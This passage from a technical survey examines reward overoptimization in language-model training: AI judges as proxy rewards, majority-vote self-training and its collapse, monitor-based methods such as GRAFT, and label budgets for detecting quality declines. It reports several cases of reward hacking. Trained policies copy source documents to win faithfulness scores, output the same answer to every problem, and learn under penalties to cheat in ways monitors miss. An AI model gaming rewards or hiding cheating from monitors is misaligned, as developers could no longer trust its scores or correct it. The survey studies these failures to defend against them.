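*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), however, found no robust evidence that judges broadly miss errors made by their own underlying model. Models answered questions from passages in which the researchers had planted contradictions, and judges checked the answers against the original passages. Having the original passages probably helped, because judges could look up the relevant facts instead of relying on what they had learned in training.

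Researchers often use related models for the reward and the evaluation. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), GPT-5-mini supplied judge-based proxy rewards, while GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 scored parts of the "true" reward. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) used a gold evaluator and proxies from a single model family, Qwen3. The paper warns that fine-tuned judges might increasingly share their parent models' preferences as the policy's outputs change. It suggests comparing the gold evaluator with its parent model on early and late outputs, but adds that agreement wouldn't establish what people would prefer.

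Two judges can disagree about ordinary answers and still both overrate the same exploit, so disagreement doesn't prove that they are independent. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) re-scored its policies' answers with two judges from different model families, without giving either judge the training rubric. The judges disagreed on about 12% of items, which the researchers take as a sign that they scored independently. The study also gave both judges a reference answer, which is a better safeguard.

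Developers can check a judge against human labels, but a small check may overstate how well the two agree. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers tuned a judge until it matched human labels 80% of the time on a small subset of their data, but it matched only 51.9% of the time on the full set. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) cites a result by Afrin and Shihab that judge scores alone, without outside labels, can't identify the shared part of the error. The reason is much the same as why proxy scores can't distinguish the bad-C world from the good-C world.

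### AI feedback as the reward

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model compares or scores answers, often using written principles, and its judgments replace human preference labels. This makes the judge the proxy for the true metric, so training favors answers that the judge overrates.

An AI judge still relies on human judgement, but from an earlier stage. People wrote the text that trained the judge, labelled the examples that tuned it and chose the principles. Under the levels of access described earlier, these are mostly prior labels, and few of them concern the outputs of the policy being trained.

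*Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer* (Nagori, November 2026) illustrates how badly this can go. Nagori trained models to answer questions from documents supplied with each question. Developers often rate such systems with reference-free judges, which don't see a correct answer. One of the judges' main criteria is faithfulness, or whether the documents support the answer. Nagori rewarded the models using word-based proxies for the judges' criteria, which take little compute, rather than a judge's scores.

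The models learned to copy the documents. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, the trained policies averaged 0.21 accuracy, compared with 0.51 for the base model, counting only answers that a policy stated itself. A reference-free judge would still rate the copied text as highly faithful, because a document always supports its own sentences. Across twelve retrained policies, more copying correlated with lower accuracy (−0.74). Accuracy fell where copied text replaced the answer. Policies that stated their answer before copying still gave an answer, but with a lot of unnecessary text after it.

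The reward came from word-based proxies, so the study doesn't measure what happens when a policy trains directly on a judge's scores. But it does suggest that a held-out faithfulness judge would not have helped in these runs, because it would have scored the copying well.

The share of missing scores might have been a better warning. RAGAS, a software package for rating these systems, returned no faithfulness score for 28% to 41% of the answers from policies that copied heavily, compared with 4% to 7% of the base model's answers to the same questions. The average score excludes these answers, so a developer who looked only at the average wouldn't notice they were missing.

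Penalizing bad formatting, an obvious fix, made the problem worse: the copy rate was 0.99, compared with 0.27 when Nagori used only a cleaning step. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) also found that common defenses only shift the exploit elsewhere. Its own method gives no credit for copied sentences, or for sentences so empty that they would pass a check against the question alone.

Faithfulness scores can also penalize good behavior. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a small pilot study, RAGAS gave all twenty responses less than full marks, including five that the author considered free of unsupported claims. RAGAS treats a sentence such as "I don't have that information" as unsupported because the documents don't contain it. Training on that score would give a policy an incentive to copy from the documents and avoid admitting ignorance.

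### Which of a judge's errors spread

A judge's mistakes matter most when the policy can generalize from them. Yue and Vance tested this in 814 training runs. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and either answered short factual questions or replied "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" always earned 0.5. Each run used 750 questions for training, and the researchers measured the true reward on different ones.

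The judge's mistakes spread widely when they affected a whole kind of question, but hardly at all when they affected single answers. When a lenient judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model memorized it for that question but did not learn to make errors in general. One strict judge, however, rejected eleven of the twelve correct answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave in training about the capitals of former states. On new questions, the trained model then refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it named 94% of the capitals correctly.

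The table gives results for Llama after training on PopQA, a set of factual questions. A true reward of 100 means every answer was right, and a model that always answers "I don't know" scores 50.

| Source of the reward | True reward on new questions | Known former-state capitals refused |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 80.7 | n/a |
| Answer key | 83.7 | 2% |
| Much stronger judge (Claude Sonnet 5.5) | 84.2 | 0% |
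| Qwen3.5-9B judge, default strictness | 81.7 | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B judge, accepting 35% of answers | 69.0 | 98% |
| Model's own majority vote | 82.9 | 11% |

The damage from the strictest setting shows up in the average, but damage from a milder one may not. When the researchers set two of the judges to accept as many answers as the answer key did, Llama's true reward was still 81 to 82, yet it refused 38% to 42% of the questions about former-state capitals. To check the cause, they copied the Qwen judge's verdicts at that setting and changed only the twelve on former-state capitals. The refusal rate was 5% when all twelve were accepted and 90% when all twelve were rejected.

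A panel of five judges didn't prevent this. At the strict setting, its majority vote rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the two trained models refused to name 85% and 95% of the capitals they had known. Training can therefore turn a doubt that several judges share into near-total refusal on the affected questions, while overall accuracy and the rate of "I don't know" look normal for a grader that strict.

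A well-calibrated judge can do better. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used about a hundred labels to make a judge's stated probabilities match how often answers were right, then used those probabilities as the reward. The judge had no access to reference answers during training. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, rose by 4.65 points for a policy with 1.7 billion parameters. On 1,758 training problems that the base model mostly got wrong, rewards from the judge still helped, but less than rewards from the answer key. The judge was overconfident on these problems even after calibration. It gave the policy's answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were correct.

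### Learning from a monitor without training against it

Developers can also use a judge to monitor for cheating, such as code that passes the tests without solving the problem. The simplest response is to penalize whatever the judge flags, but as with other detectors used in the reward, this can train the policy to cheat in ways the judge misses.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, propose a method called GRAFT (gradient routing adapter fine-tuning) that leaves the reward alone. It has three steps:

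1. The monitor flags attempts that seem to involve cheating.
2. A flagged attempt still receives its reward, but the resulting update can change only an adapter, a set of extra parameters added for this purpose.
3. After training, the developers remove the adapter.

Cheating that the monitor misses gets no more reward than cheating it catches, so the policy has no incentive to hide its cheating. Hu and colleagues found that removing the adapter could also prevent cheating that the monitor couldn't detect. This may be because both kinds of cheating depend on some of the same learned changes, which the adapter absorbs.

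The accompanying paper, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026), tested models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters. Reward penalties led models to cheat in undetected ways, while GRAFT reduced or stopped the unintended behavior and kept the improvement on the intended task. The paper also reports a similar effect in a model with 32 billion parameters, which learned from the recorded work of stronger models, including their cheating, without learning to cheat. Hu and colleagues caution that their experiments cover only small models and simple monitors, so it isn't clear that the method would work on a frontier model.

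GRAFT can work with a monitor that misses some cheating, but the monitor must correctly identify some of it. The monitor is therefore a partial source of truth, because someone has to decide what counts as cheating. In the bad-C world, a monitor that flagged only some C answers might be enough. If nobody suspected C, no answers would go to the adapter, and the policy would learn to give C as before.

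The monitor also has to be fairly precise. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes an attempt to replace the monitor with a direction in the model's internal numbers, computed from about 20 pairs of honest and cheating solutions to programming problems. The direction worked in simple settings but was not precise enough in realistic ones.

### Training on the model's own majority vote

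Some methods use neither labels nor a judge. *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning; Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) samples 64 answers to each question and treats the most common final answer as correct. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches it and 0 otherwise. The model trains on the test questions, but without the correct answers.

The table shows single-attempt accuracy before and after training. AIME 2024 is a difficult 30-problem mathematics competition, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

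| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.8 → 0 | 40.8 → 51.0 | not reported |

These are large gains for a method with no labels. Zuo and colleagues based the number of training passes on the size of each dataset, using 80 for AIME and 10 for MATH-500, and their stated procedure doesn't use true answers to pick a checkpoint. But the gains depend on the model and the subject. Mistral-Nemo solved almost no AIME problems before training, and its score then fell to zero.

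A model can improve this much without learning to solve any new problem. Suppose it attempts 100 problems. On 60 of them, its most common answer is right, and it gives that answer half the time. On the other 40, its most common answer is wrong, and it gives the right one 20% of the time. A single attempt is correct 38% of the time on average. If training makes the model always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 60% overall but falls from 20% to zero on the 40 problems where that answer is wrong. A majority vote over the original model's answers would also have scored 60%, so training only lets the model reach the same accuracy in one attempt.

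*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether the answer is right or wrong. Researchers call this sharpening. The reward can therefore bring out ability the model already has, as long as the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer can instead earn the reward and gain votes in every round.

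Yue and Vance's experiments fit this account. They rewarded a model for giving the answer it had given most often before training, and for saying "I don't know" when its earlier answers had disagreed. Averaged over six combinations of model and dataset, the true reward was within 0.2 points of what training on the answer key achieved. The answer key did so little better because what the model learned from it barely carried over to new questions, where it corrected about one more answer in a hundred. Both kinds of training mainly taught the model to recognize its own uncertainty without sampling 32 answers. The runs lasted only 120 steps and included a KL penalty, so they don't test heavy optimization.

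Sharpening may not explain all of the gains. Zuo and colleagues found that the majority vote itself became more accurate during training on a set of competition problems, so the model improved beyond its original vote. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports that even incorrect majority votes can improve reasoning, possibly because a wrong vote still gives many answers the correct reward. If the right answer has 10% of the votes and the winning wrong answer has 20%, the other 70% are wrong and correctly earn nothing. Training still reinforces the wrong answer on that problem, so any benefit would have to appear on other problems.

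Some of the reported gains may come from something other than voting. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) notes that researchers haven't settled when label-free training works, and that improvements can also come from spurious rewards or from test problems in a model's training data. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* cites work in which Qwen models improved even with random rewards. This makes the large Qwen gains harder to interpret, so the smaller Llama gains deserve more weight.

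### When self-training collapses

Longer training on large datasets can end much worse. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, 2025) used the majority-vote reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems. For all three, accuracy on separate test problems peaked at about double the base model's. On two of the sets, this peak matched the accuracy from training with correct answers.

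On the third set, DAPO, which has about 17,400 harder problems, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. Training with correct answers kept improving the model past that point. During the collapse, the majority-vote reward jumped towards its maximum, and the KL divergence from the base policy rose sharply. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

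Giving the same answer to every problem is an optimal policy when the reward is the model's agreement with itself. If every sampled answer is "0", they all agree and each earns a reward of 1. *Co-rewarding* (2025) recorded a policy that did this, writing correct reasoning and then giving 0 as its final answer.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) later found similar failures with majority voting and self-certainty, which rewards a model for being confident about each next word. Every model it tested eventually failed under long training, except that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which is specialized in mathematics, remained stable with majority voting on mathematics problems. With self-certainty, even that model collapsed after about 200 steps.

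*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) argues that the collapse spreads between problems. A model trained on a single problem would only grow more confident in its first majority answer. But because all problems share the same parameters, a small change that favors one answer everywhere can reinforce itself across the whole dataset. The researchers found that collapse grew with the size of the training set, and that removing the shared direction of change prevented it.

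Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the 30 AIME problems and saw no collapse. The model settled on one answer to each problem, and then it could earn almost no more reward because all its answers already agreed. This may also be why Zuo and colleagues' runs on small test sets didn't collapse.

Shafayat and colleagues' main remedy for collapse is to stop training early, using true answers to decide when. They set aside 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems with known answers, and stopped when accuracy on those problems peaked. Accuracy on other test sets was close to its best at the same point, so this small set was enough to locate the peak. The doubling in accuracy is the gain at these peaks, and a developer without any true answers would need another way to find them.

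They also tried two remedies that can work without labels:

- The base model votes once on every problem, and training uses those fixed answers throughout. The policy can no longer earn more by changing what the majority says. This stabilized training and achieved similar accuracy.
- Training uses only the third of the problems on which the base model agreed with itself most. This delayed collapse through three passes over the data, and accuracy became comparable to training with correct answers on the full set.

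Both results suggest that a developer with no labels could avoid the worst outcome. The sudden jumps in reward and KL divergence would also be visible without true answers, so a detector could catch the collapse. A slower decline is harder to detect. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that the accuracy of the majority answers was already falling before performance dropped sharply, and measuring that accuracy requires true labels. Training was stable when the researchers excluded the wrong majority answers, but they needed the correct answers to identify the wrong ones.

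### Agreement can't correct a shared error

None of these remedies fixes a majority that was wrong from the start. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the error in a vote into chance and bias. Chance error arises because a finite sample of answers may not reflect how often the model gives each one. Bias arises when the model's most likely answer is wrong. The paper's method reduces the harm from chance but does not address bias, because bias is generally impossible to identify without outside supervision.

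Voting over more samples can make the result worse. If a model gives a wrong answer 45% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, the wrong answer wins the vote about two-thirds of the time with 64 samples and 96% of the time with 1,000. A developer who sees only the answers can't distinguish this case from one in which the 45% answer is right.

A vote among copies of one model can't correct errors that the copies share. Random samples vary enough for a vote to correct slips in arithmetic, but a misconception that the model learned in pretraining will appear in most of them. Ensemble disagreement has the same limit. Eisenstein and colleagues found reward models that all favored lists, so disagreement among them would not reveal that bias.

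### What a checkable answer adds

Tasks with checkable answers avoid this problem because a test or a reference answer provides information that didn't come from the model. In mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with the known one, and in coding it can run tests. Each check effectively measures the true metric on the current policy's output and takes almost no time or money, so developers can check every answer in training.

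This explains why Shafayat and colleagues' model kept improving when trained against correct answers, on the same problems where training on the majority vote led to collapse. A false answer received no reward, however often the model gave it. Partial checks can help too. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* adds external tools to the vote, so a failed check can overturn a popular answer. This doesn't require the reference answer, but it does require a claim that a tool can test.

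A checker covers only part of what developers care about. Wen and colleagues' programs could pass the two easiest tests and still be wrong. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* includes a multiple-choice task in which some questions come with a hint, and the proxy rewards the hinted answer even when it is wrong. The proxy compares the policy's answer with the hinted one exactly, but a policy that learns to follow the hint can get the full proxy reward while its true score falls.

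For essays, advice or summaries there may be no such check, and a majority vote is no easier to obtain, because two good essays on the same subject will almost never match word for word. Something has to decide whether they agree. If another language model decides, its errors enter the reward just as any other AI judge's would.

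## How few true labels would be enough?

A few hundred to a few thousand human judgements are probably enough to detect a large decline in quality, but detecting small declines or rare failures can take tens of thousands or more. The number also depends on whether developers want to locate the peak in the true score, repair the reward model or certify the final model. None of these tasks requires the millions of bits in Marklund and colleagues' lower bound, because developers aren't trying to specify an objective that is safe to maximize fully.

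### Noticing a decline

Suppose labelers compare each checkpoint's answers with a fixed set of reference answers, and the true win rate falls from 55% to 50% between two checkpoints. If labelers judge the two checkpoints on different prompts, the number of comparisons needed for each one is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two win rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real fall. Here n is about 1,560, or 3,120 for both checkpoints. At that rate, the eight evaluations in Moskovitz and colleagues' threshold search would take about 12,500 human comparisons.

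Testing both checkpoints on the same prompts reduces the number needed, because some prompts are easy or hard for both. Miller (2024) recommends this in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains that only the items on which one model succeeds and the other fails show which model is better. If the checkpoints' results differ on 20% of prompts, about 620 prompts are enough.

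Labelers can also compare the two checkpoints' answers directly. Under the usual preference formula, a fall in win rate from 55% to 50% against the same references means labelers prefer the newer checkpoint's answer 45% of the time. Detecting this preference takes about 780 comparisons in all.

| Fall in win rate | Total judgements, different prompts | Total judgements, same prompts | Direct comparisons |
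|---|---|---|---|
| 55% to 45% | 780 | 300 | 200 |
| 55% to 50% | 3,120 | 1,240 | 780 |
| 55% to 53% | 19,500 | 7,800 | 4,800 |

These figures come from formulas, not an experiment, and they assume independent judgements that measure what developers care about. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) gives a similar figure for machine translation, estimating that detecting a one-point difference between two systems takes at least 10,000 judgements, even from an ideal annotator.

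Fewer labels can be enough when scores have finer gradations than win or lose. In one of Miller's examples, 969 questions are enough to detect a 3-point difference, about the size of the decline in *Rubric Dropout*'s medical run. The example assumes that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5.

Related questions provide less information than independent ones. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions, many about the same passages. Miller found that accounting for this overlap tripled the standard error, which makes the test about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. Rating more answers to the same question also helps less than rating answers to new questions. In another of Miller's examples, rating ten answers instead of one to each of 198 questions lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Using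 the same number of labels on 1,980 different questions would lower it to about 4.2.

### Stopping when the evidence is clear

If developers check the results as labels arrive and stop early when the answer seems obvious, each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. With an ordinary significance test, ten evenly spaced checks raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 19%.

A sequential test allows for this. Wald's classical version tracks the ratio of the results' probability under one hypothesis to their probability under another, and stops when that ratio passes a fixed limit. A fixed-size test needs 780 judgements for the direct comparison above. With the same error rates, Wald's test needs about 490 on average if labelers prefer the newer checkpoint 45% of the time, and about 290 if they prefer it 50% of the time.

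Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, add an AI judge. Their method, SOLD, decides whether an update made a model's accuracy better, worse or neither, within a chosen tolerance. For each prompt, the outcome Y is 1 if only the new version is right, −1 if only the old one is, and 0 otherwise. The judge predicts the outcome for every prompt, and a person labels one prompt at a time. Each label gives an estimate of the change in accuracy,

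Z = μ + (Y − m)/w,

where μ is the judge's average prediction over all prompts, m is its prediction for this prompt, and w is how often SOLD picks this prompt relative to picking at random. The second term corrects the judge's errors on average.

SOLD then treats each estimate as a bet against a claim, such as "accuracy has not fallen by more than 5 points". The bettor starts with 1 unit of wealth. If the claim is true, no bet is profitable on average, so the chance of ever reaching 40 units is at most 1 in 40, however often the developers check the results. SOLD rejects the claim when wealth reaches 40 units. Two such claims can be true at once, so the total chance of a wrong decision is at most 5%.

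This is safer than relying on the judge's scores alone. If the judge shares the reward model's errors, developers need more labels, but the 5% limit on wrong decisions still holds.

In simulations with 3,000 prompts and a tolerance of 5 points, SOLD needed 23 to 159 labels per decision when the two versions gave the same final answer to 85% of the prompts. It needed 128 to 1,535 when their answers always differed, as free-form answers usually do. The hardest case was a true gain of 7 points, only 2 above the tolerance, which took 1,535 labels with a judge that was 84% accurate and 518 with one that was 99.9% accurate.

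The obvious alternative is to label mainly the prompts on which the judge is unsure. In the hardest case, this required more labels as the judge improved, from 1,426 at 93.3% accuracy to 2,743 at 99.9%. The method rarely checks confident predictions, so w is small for them and a single error would make Z hugely wrong. The test has to keep its bets small in case that happens. SOLD avoids this by checking confident predictions in proportion to how wrong they could be.

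Zhou and colleagues also replayed SOLD on answers that human annotators had marked. On average, random labelling without a judge needed 2.4 times as many labels as SOLD. But when the true gain was only 0.8 to 2.4 points above the tolerance, labelling every question on which the versions gave different answers took just 1.9 times as many. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey, warns that telling close models apart may take almost the full test set. Zhou and colleagues also cite a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that when labellers pick prompts at random, a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can save at most half of the labels.

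### Locating the peak

The true score is nearly flat around its peak, so detecting a difference between neighbouring checkpoints takes many labels, but choosing the wrong one lowers the score only slightly. Developers can decide how large a drop in true score would matter to them and collect enough labels to detect it. Shafayat and colleagues needed only about 170 problems with known answers because their model collapsed so completely. SLOP's 200 calibration questions also had known answers.

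If the true score rises to a single peak and then falls, developers who have saved twelve checkpoints can find the best one with five evaluations. They first evaluate the 5th and the 8th. If the 5th scores higher, the peak must be among the first seven, and they continue the search there. At 1,560 judgements per evaluation, the search takes 7,800 judgements, compared with about 18,700 for evaluating all twelve. It can miss the best checkpoint if a result is noisy or the curve has more than one peak.

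### Forecasting the gain from earlier ratings

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, try to forecast the true score before any optimization takes place. Their method, PACE, starts with a pool of outputs that each have a proxy score and ratings from at least two people. It then predicts how much the average human rating would rise if optimization gave more weight to outputs with high proxy scores:

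gain ≈ A·d + B·d²,

where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The coefficients are

- A = √2 × average(J·z);
- B = average(J·z²) − ⅔ × average(J·z) × average(z³).

J is an output's human rating minus the average rating, and z is its proxy score measured in standard deviations from the average. A positive A means light optimization helps, and a negative B means the gain slows as optimization continues. The formula has the same shape as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, with A in place of α and −B in place of β. But they fitted their curve to gold scores over a wide range, while PACE's formula is an approximation for small d.

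The researchers tested PACE on summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated. One person's ratings were the proxy, and the average of the others' ratings was the true metric. In a fourth test, GPT-4o's scores were the proxy for human ratings of the summaries. In each test, PACE estimated A and B from 30% of the items and predicted the gain on the rest. The table gives the average error at a KL divergence of 0.10, as a share of the average gain.

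| Data | Error with A and B | Error with A alone |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 8% | 14% |
| Translations | 10% | 15% |
| Stories | 4% | 5% |
| Summaries, GPT-4o as proxy | 17% | 24% |

These forecasts are good, and they depend on human judgement. Fitting a curve directly to the calibration ratings worked about as well, so the formula may not matter much. The calibration set for the summaries contained 480 items. Choi and colleagues' illustration uses 300, which would take 600 ratings if two people rated each item. A second expert rating of each summary reduced the average error in B from 0.062 to 0.043.

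The main weakness is that the researchers checked forecasts mostly up to a KL divergence of 0.10, which even best-of-2 usually exceeds, at about 0.19. Extending the curve to find the peak gives implausibly varied answers. For the experts' ratings of summaries, the average coefficients would put the peak at a KL divergence of about 0.6 for factual consistency and 34 for coherence. Choi and colleagues warn against extending the curve this way, because a negative B doesn't imply that the true score will eventually fall.

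In the three-answer example, the forecast can be wrong even with perfect ratings of all three answers. In the bad-C world, those ratings give an A of 0.194 and a B of −0.008, so the forecast keeps rising for as far as the policy can move, while the true score peaks at a KL divergence of 0.6. The forecast misses this peak because C is so rare under the base policy that it barely affects either coefficient. PACE could still distinguish the bad-C world from its mirror, where A is negative.

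Choi and colleagues also trained a policy with DPO, using a second reward model in place of human ratings. The average gain was 0.021 and the average forecast error was 0.017, so the forecast was of little use there. Training achieved only about half the gain that ideal reweighting would have produced at the same distance.

### Repairing the reward model

Labels can also improve the reward model, and for this it matters which policy wrote the labelled outputs. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied relabelling between rounds of training in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled them. The researchers then trained a new reward model and optimized a 410-million-parameter policy against it for 6,000 steps. They varied three choices:

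- **Data.** Training the reward model on all labels so far worked best. Using only the newest labels, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds, worked less well.
- **Reward models.** Averaging the scores or the weights of successive reward models did about as well as using the newest one. Ensembles improved markedly with larger reward models, and nearly matched the results of training on all the labels.
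- **Starting point.** Restarting each round from the base policy was the most reliable. Policies that continued from the previous round often couldn't recover from earlier overoptimization, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds. Starting partway between the old and new policies gave steady improvement but didn't catch up.

In the first round, the gold score became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the base policy still had positive gold scores at that divergence. This held even when the reward model trained on only the newest 1,000 labels, so the improvement didn't come just from having more labels. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

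All of these labels came from a gold model, which is more consistent than people are. About 1,000 fresh labels per round were enough to repair a small reward model's errors relative to the gold model, but more might be needed if people provided them. Measuring the effect took far more gold scores than the repair did, about 40,000 per round, because the researchers scored answers to 2,000 held-out prompts every 300 steps.

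### Choosing which outputs to label

Fresh labels help because optimization makes the harmful errors common. In the three-answer example, about 150 comparisons between C and another answer are enough to tell whether C is good. If developers label random pairs from the base policy, they need about 3,800 labels to get those 150 comparisons. If the pairs come from the optimized policy in the bad-C world, they need about 1,200 at the point where the true score peaks and about 420 at 1/λ = 100, where the true score is well past its peak. Developers who can identify rare, high-scoring outputs before training could sample them deliberately and avoid most of this labeling.

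Researchers disagree about which pairs are best to label. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) favours pairs with nearly equal rewards, because labelers' choices between them are hardest to predict. Under the usual preference formula, a label on a pair with equal rewards carries about 2.4 times as much information about the reward gap as one on a pair whose rewards differ by 2. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) instead favour pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, which they say give a better signal for fine-tuning. They matched or beat the results from standard datasets with as little as one-sixth of the labels.

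The evidence that careful selection of examples to label beats random selection is mixed. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) reports significant gains when human labels are scarce. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) trained policies with DPO on an AI judge's labels and found that random selection was hard to beat with an uncertainty-based method. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) trained reward models for simulated control tasks and found that no selection method beat random selection when the labels came from crowd workers. The researchers suspect that the workers had conflicting preferences. None of these papers directly measures how many labels are needed to prevent overoptimization, so the one-sixth figure may not apply to that problem.

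### Certifying the final model

Certifying average quality takes fairly few labels. With 1,000 fresh comparisons, developers can estimate a win rate near 50% to within about 3 points. Detecting a change in rare failures takes many more. If seriously harmful answers rise from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, the win rate changes by at most a tenth of a point. Detecting the rise by counting the harmful answers takes about 23,500 outputs from each checkpoint.

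Developers may only need to know that failures are rarer than some limit. If a failure has probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n reaches about 3/p. So 3,000 outputs without a failure are enough to rule out a rate of one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, but ruling out one in a million takes 3 million. If labelers miss half the failures, these numbers double.

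Finding failures takes far fewer labels when we know where they occur. Suppose a model fails on 10% of the prompts about one subject, and that subject makes up 1% of all prompts. These failures occur on only one in 1,000 prompts overall, but labeling about 30 outputs on that subject would probably reveal one. This only works for failures that someone has thought to look for.

### Reusing the same evaluation set

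The bias from selecting on an evaluation score can grow when developers reuse the same questions for many decisions. Suppose 100 models answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions by flipping coins. A developer reverses the answers of every model that scores below 50%, then combines all 100 by majority vote. The combination will score about 60% on those questions but about 50% on new ones. The evaluation score has become another proxy for performance on new questions, even though every label is correct.

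In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) list checking a stopping condition as one way this happens. They also prove that if the earlier results fit into k bits, the chance of a misleading score grows by a factor of at most 2ᵏ. A run with 20 scheduled checks can stop at any of them or continue to the end, so it has 21 possible outcomes and reveals at most 4.4 bits. With 5,000 independent questions, developers could use the results of seven such runs to choose their next settings and still have at most about a 5% chance that the next score is off by more than 5 points. With 1,000 questions, the bound already exceeds 25% after one run. These are worst-case limits, but they assume that developers learn only when each run stopped, not the scores themselves, which would reveal more.

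Dwork and colleagues' algorithm, Thresholdout, limits what developers learn about the evaluation set. Developers submit a measurement, such as a model's accuracy, and the algorithm computes it on both the training set and the evaluation set. If the two results differ by no more than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns only the training result. Otherwise, it returns the evaluation result with added noise and counts this toward a fixed limit. Once it reaches the limit, it stops returning results. Developers can submit a huge number of measurements, as long as few of them produce differences above the threshold.

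To guarantee that 100 measurements are accurate to within 5 points, with at most a 5% chance that any of them is off by more and a budget of ten differences, the simpler of the paper's two bounds requires about 55 million evaluation examples. Collecting a new set of about 1,660 examples for every measurement would take only 166,000 in total. Much smaller sets may work in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

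Developers are most tempted to reuse labels when the labels are permanent, as with reference answers in mathematics or a fixed pool of outputs for best-of-n. When people rate free-form answers, each new checkpoint needs new ratings anyway, so developers can use new prompts without collecting more ratings than they otherwise would. They can still test checkpoints on the same prompts by having the old and new checkpoints both answer the new prompts and asking labelers to compare the two answers.
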